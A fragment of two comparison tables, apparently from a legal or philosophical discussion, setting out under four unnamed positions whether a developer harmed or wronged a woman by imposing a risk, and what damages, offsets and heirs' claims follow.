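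| Did it harm her? | Not by itself, but fear or changed plans may have | Probably not | No | Only if never existing can be a loss |
| Did the developer wrong her? | Yes, and knowing of the risk was not consenting to it | Yes | Only if it also risked a collapse that she might have been born into | Probably not |
| Could she win damages today? | Possibly for serious distress, in some American courts | No | No | No |
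| What is the price? | $17,800, plus any proven loss from fear or changed plans | $17,800, perhaps less the part that pays for worry | Nothing for herself, but she may inherit an unpaid fee | Nothing |
| Do benefits cancel it? | Only free ones that a careful developer would not also have given her | The same | They may have reduced the fee she inherits | There is nothing to cancel |
| Who collects? | She does, or her heirs | She does, or her heirs | She does, if the debt has outlived its first owner | Nobody |
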